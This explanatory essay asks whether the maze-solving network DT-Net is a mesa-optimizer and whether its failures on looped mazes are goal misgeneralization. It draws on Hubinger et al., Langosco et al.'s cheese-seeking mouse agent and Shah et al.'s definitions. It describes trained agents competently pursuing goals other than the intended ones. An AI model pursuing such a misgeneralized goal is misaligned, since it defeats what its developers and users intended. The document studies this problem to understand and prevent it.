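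The Sokoban work suggests where to look inside DT-Net. The version of dead-end filling that can recover from a swapped state needs a separate mark for each direction to show whether an endpoint lies that way. If DT-Net uses this version, its 128 channels may include four groups, one per direction, joined by kernels that copy each mark to the next cell. But DT-Net may spread each mark over many channels, as HRM seems to do with its route, in which case inspecting the channels one by one would not be enough.

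## Is such a network an optimizer, and is its failure goal misgeneralization?

Garriga-Alonso examined his maze network because he wanted an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimization process towards some objective. He decided that it was "technically a learned optimizer", though not a very useful one. Knutson and colleagues suggested that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures on mazes with loops. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. A system can fit either description without fitting the other.

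### What makes a network an optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective can differ from the training loss because training selects networks for their outputs, not for the objective that produced them.

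The definition is about what happens inside a system, not what the system achieves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without running any optimization algorithm, because its designer did the optimizing. So neither DT-Net's accuracy nor its close agreement with the dead-end filling program on final masks can show that it is an optimizer. Whether it is one depends on its intermediate steps, where the evidence for dead-end filling is good but incomplete. If the network does fill dead ends, we still have to ask whether dead-end filling counts as optimization.

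The definition of an optimizer requires a space of candidates. In an acyclic maze, exactly one path leads from the start to each other open cell, so a 9×9 maze with 49 open cells has only 48 paths to try, one of which ends at the goal. Dead-end filling doesn't represent these paths separately and stores only a mask of the open cells. If we instead count every possible mask as a candidate, there are $2^{47}$, or about 140 trillion, with the endpoints fixed. But filling passes through a single series of masks, each with fewer open cells than the last, and never compares two alternatives.

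The best case for calling dead-end filling a search treats each cell as a candidate. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes optimizers that try out and evaluate explicit options (selection) from those that steer along a single path, like a heat-seeking missile (control). The definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only selection. Demski's most basic example of selection is a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others, and dead-end filling is a filter that runs repeatedly. A cell is only part of an answer, but *Searching for Search*, a post on looking for search inside transformers, points out that a search can work through a problem's constraints, so its candidates need not look like solutions. A dead end is such a constraint, since no route can pass through it.

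It is harder to find an objective. The endpoint map marks two cells as protected, but it doesn't assign a score to any route or mask. Filling does maximize something, because it always ends with the largest self-supporting set of cells:

$$C^* = \arg\max_{C\ \text{self-supporting}} |C|$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of cells in the set $C$. The rule never computes this number for the whole maze or compares it between two sets. Each cell only counts its own open neighbours. Although we can prove that the result is a maximum, the proof is not part of the rule's computation, so dead-end filling is closer to the bottle cap than to a program that plans.

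On a strict reading, a network that only applies a fixed local rule, without representing or comparing whole routes, is not searching and so is not a mesa-optimizer. This also applies to the version of filling that can recover from a swapped state, because it can correct its marks but doesn't propose or evaluate routes.

The strict reading also has problems. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that the strict reading would exclude even humans, the supposed standard example, because most of their optimization is implicit.

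Looser definitions include too much. *Searching for Search* describes search in general as shrinking a large space of candidates to a single solution. Dead-end filling fits, but so does an image classifier, which narrows a huge range of possible images to one label and which the post suggests intuitively shouldn't count. The post also quotes a definition by Alex Flint, in which an optimizing system moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. DT-Net fits this well, since it solved the right maze even after researchers gave it the finished state from another one. But even very simple computations can recover from disturbances. The rule that repeatedly replaces $z$ with $(z+1)/2$ also fits the definition, because it returns to 1 after any disturbance.

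### Does a general solution have to be a search?

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to explain why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. A general method for finding a path through any maze takes fewer words to describe than a list of the turns through one long, complicated maze. If training is biased toward short descriptions, it might produce an optimizer that solves all mazes, even if the training data contained only one.

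DT-Net supports half of this argument, because it learned a procedure from small mazes that works on much larger ones. But dead-end filling is also short and general, and it isn't an optimizer on the strict definition. A preference for short descriptions can therefore favour a general algorithm that isn't a search.

The same problem affects their model of why varied tasks should favour search. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimization in total, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. A network that does $x$ bits of optimization itself, each time it runs, costs $f(x)$ bits to build. Training spreads what is left over $N$ kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. The best amount of internal search is then

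$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x)=N$, so more internal search is worthwhile until one further bit of it takes $N$ bits to build. One local rule solves all 50,000 training mazes, even though they look varied, so $N$ is 1. If each maze needed its own policy, $N$ would be 50,000, and it would be worth using many more bits to build search.

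Hubinger and colleagues also expected weight sharing and recurrence to favour mesa-optimizers, and DT-Net has both. They expected a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, because it would favour heuristics worked out in advance. The networks that Bansal and colleagues penalized for long run times may fit this, but nobody identified what those networks had learned. One small network is weak evidence against a theory that Hubinger and colleagues meant mainly for more advanced systems.

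### What does the ability to connect new endpoints show?

Garriga-Alonso called the network an optimizer because its algorithm can connect any two endpoints and so can serve many goals. However, he considered the range of goals too limited to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. A 9×9 maze has 25 rooms and therefore 300 possible pairs of endpoints, but these are all the same kind of goal. A user can't ask for a route that avoids a particular cell or, once there are loops, for the shortest route.

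*Searching for Search* calls this kind of flexibility retargetability and treats it as a likely sign of search. A general-purpose search has to take its target as an input, since the same machinery must work for many targets. Dead-end filling also takes its endpoints as an input. DT-Net's success with new pairs shows that it has not simply memorized routes, and the moved-goal experiment shows that it keeps using the image while it runs.

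Handling different endpoints doesn't show that the network is an optimizer, because every function responds to its inputs. A calculator can add any two numbers without searching for their sum. The endpoints also vary from maze to maze in training, so a new pair is not a new kind of task. Dead-end filling doesn't depend on there being a route between just two places. If a third cell were protected from being filled, the same rule would keep all the corridors needed to connect the three.

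In a talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso said he expected a network that plans to store candidate plans together with evaluations of how good they are. Finding these would be much stronger evidence of search than finding dead-end filling, which uses neither. The Sokoban network comes closer because it stores competing plans, but it doesn't compare their lengths.

### Search or heuristic?

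The AI Safety Camp team that planned to study maze-solving transformers used a different distinction, between search and heuristics. In their terms, a model searches if it explicitly considers possible future steps when it chooses the next one. It uses a heuristic if it relies on a shortcut learned in training, such as a remembered solution to a pattern that appears in many mazes. They recognized that some methods fall between the two.

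Dead-end filling is one of these. Each cell's update depends only on its neighbours' current state, so the rule doesn't look ahead. But it provably solves every acyclic maze, so it isn't a rough shortcut.

The team expected that a model that searches would cope better with unfamiliar mazes than one that relies on heuristics. They proposed testing models on larger mazes and on mazes with several valid paths. DT-Net does extremely well on larger mazes but badly on those with several paths, so its results don't show which kind of model it is. An exact algorithm that works only on certain kinds of maze would behave this way.

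*searching for searching for search* goes further and argues that looking for search inside networks is so conceptually difficult that it may not be worth pursuing. The maze networks give this view some support, because once we know that DT-Net approximately fills dead ends, we can predict that it will keep loops, whether or not we call the procedure a search.

### The mouse that ignores the cheese

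A system can pursue the wrong goal without searching. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* describes a simple feed-forward network that does no search and moves towards the nearest key because keys usually lead to a reward. The network could fail badly when keys no longer lead to one.

The standard example of goal misgeneralization also takes place in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, so its capabilities had generalized, but it used them to reach the wrong place. If it had got stuck or wandered at random, they would have called this a failure of capability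 generalization instead.

They also varied how far from the corner the cheese could appear in training. The agent kept using the corner as a stand-in for the cheese until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. In another version, they trained the agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent takes:

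$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first, $p_{\text{agt}}$, adds up the path's likelihood for agents pursuing each possible reward $R$. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}$, does the same for each possible "device" $d$, a fixed policy with no goal. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

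They tried this on a small grid. When the policy went to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation. Lower is better, so the policy counted as an agent. For a policy that had memorized one path and got lost from a new start, the values were 72 and 69, so the device explanation was slightly better.

Some evidence suggests that the mouse's destination can be changed separately from its ability to navigate. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects several studies of this agent, including one in which adding a "top-right vector" made the mouse go to the top right.

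### The case for calling the loop failures goal misgeneralization

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a broader definition that covers any learning system. The system's behaviour only has to be consistent with a goal, meaning that we can view it as performing some task well. The system does not have to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. DT-Net's behaviour on looped mazes meets all three criteria they used to choose their examples.

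- **The model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting.** DT-Net solves acyclic mazes with dead-end starts and fails on looped ones.
- **It visibly keeps its capabilities.** It still removes the dead ends from looped mazes.
- **We can attribute a goal to it, some non-trivial task that it performs almost perfectly.** Here the task is to remove every dead end and keep everything else. DT-Net's masks almost always matched those of a program for this task.

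On the third point, the maze network is an unusually clear case because Knutson and colleagues could check DT-Net's answers cell by cell. Researchers usually infer a mistaken goal from the general direction of an agent's behaviour.

The failure also has the usual cause of goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues attribute to training feedback that is correct but fits several goals. The maze masks were all correct, but they fit "find the shortest route" and "remove the dead ends" equally well. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the objective was not identifiable from the training data.

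Knutson and colleagues state their conclusion more cautiously in their discussion than in their abstract. In the discussion, they write that goal misgeneralization "may be the cause" of the failures, while in the abstract they write that the results show this kind of extrapolation is "not immune" to the problem. The cautious version is easier to defend, because there are two serious objections to the argument.

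### Does an image-to-image network have a goal?

DT-Net turns one image into another, without taking actions or receiving a reward. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning, where capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward. They warn that capabilities and goals are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers.

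Shah and colleagues include supervised networks. One of their examples is a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which all the wolves were in snow. It then labelled any animal in snow as a wolf, so they interpret its goal as detecting snow. By this standard, "remove the dead ends" counts as a goal for DT-Net.

But the word "goal" may add little to a description of DT-Net. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system can be said to optimize something, since even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The goal "go to the upper right corner" is a useful summary of the mouse's behavior because it predicts the mouse's path through mazes of many shapes, while a description without a goal would have to list a move for every position. DT-Net's procedure is already as short as the goal. If we applied the agent-or-device test to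 its masks, the goal "return the largest self-supporting set" and the device "fill dead ends" would predict exactly the same output, so the result would depend almost entirely on how plausible we had considered each one beforehand.

### Is the ability to find the shortest route there at all?

Shah and colleagues also require that the model be *capable* of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, they would call the failure one of capability. They count a model as capable if a small amount of tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, would make it do the task well.

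The loop failures do not easily meet this condition, because dead-end filling has no step that could choose the shorter side of a loop or discard an attached loop. The mouse, by contrast, needs little more than a different destination.

The retraining experiments don't settle this, because Knutson and colleagues trained the new networks from scratch. A direct test would be to train the released DT-Net briefly on a small number of looped mazes and compare it with a new network given the same training. If the released network soon solved looped mazes well and the new one did not, the failure would meet the definition of goal misgeneralization. If both needed the same amount of training, DT-Net probably lacked the ability beforehand.

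The maze networks also differ from the usual examples in how they respond to more varied training. Langosco and colleagues studied an agent trained on a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Adding a few mazes with loops also helped the maze networks, but made them worse at solving larger mazes. This suggests that the networks had to learn a different procedure to handle loops, not only a different goal for the old one. The decline could also be due to the shorter routes in looped mazes.

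### The start with several exits

The failures at the start look much more like lost competence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization, in which a system acts incompetently in a new situation. These mazes have no loops, so a network that removed every dead end would make no mistakes on them. DT-Net made many, with no clear pattern, so no obvious alternative goal would explain them.

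This also weakens the case based on loops. If DT-Net's goal were to remove dead ends, it should pursue that goal wherever the start is. That description fits its behavior well only when the start is a dead end, as in training.

The table compares three readings of the network's failure. In the first, the network competently pursues the wrong goal. In the second, it has no goal but applies a fixed procedure to mazes outside that procedure's range. In the third, it has lost some of its competence.

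| Observation | Wrong goal | Fixed procedure | Lost competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net removes dead ends but keeps loops | Explained | Explained | Not explained, because the errors are too regular |
| DT-Net recovers from a swapped state | Explained | Explained if the procedure recomputes its marks | Not relevant |
| PI-Net leaves gaps in loops | Not explained | Not explained | Explained |
| DT-Net makes errors when the start has several exits | Not explained | Explained only if the procedure treats the start wrongly | Explained |

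No single interpretation accounts for every row. A fixed procedure with a faulty exception for the start accounts for all of DT-Net's behaviour without reference to a goal. The loop failures still meet the conditions in the broad definition of goal misgeneralization, except possibly the one about capability, which has not been tested.

### Different failures need different remedies

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a practical reason to distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralization. Improving a system's general competence should reduce the former but can make the latter worse, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. For example, if DT-Net became a perfect dead-end filler, all its errors on acyclic mazes would disappear, including those at starts with several exits, but it would still fail on every maze with a loop.

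Fixing the loops requires training that penalizes keeping them, and a few looped examples may penalize this only slightly. At a percolation of 0.001, for example, a perfect dead-end filler would already solve nearly all the 9×9 training mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows this kind of problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent trained to do well on average can end up with the wrong goal even if its training is close to optimal.

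As an alternative, it examines minimizing the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralization, and in grid-world experiments the existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. A similar method for a maze network would concentrate training on the looped mazes the network gets wrong, however rare they are. It could not have helped with the original 50,000 mazes, because none of them had a loop.
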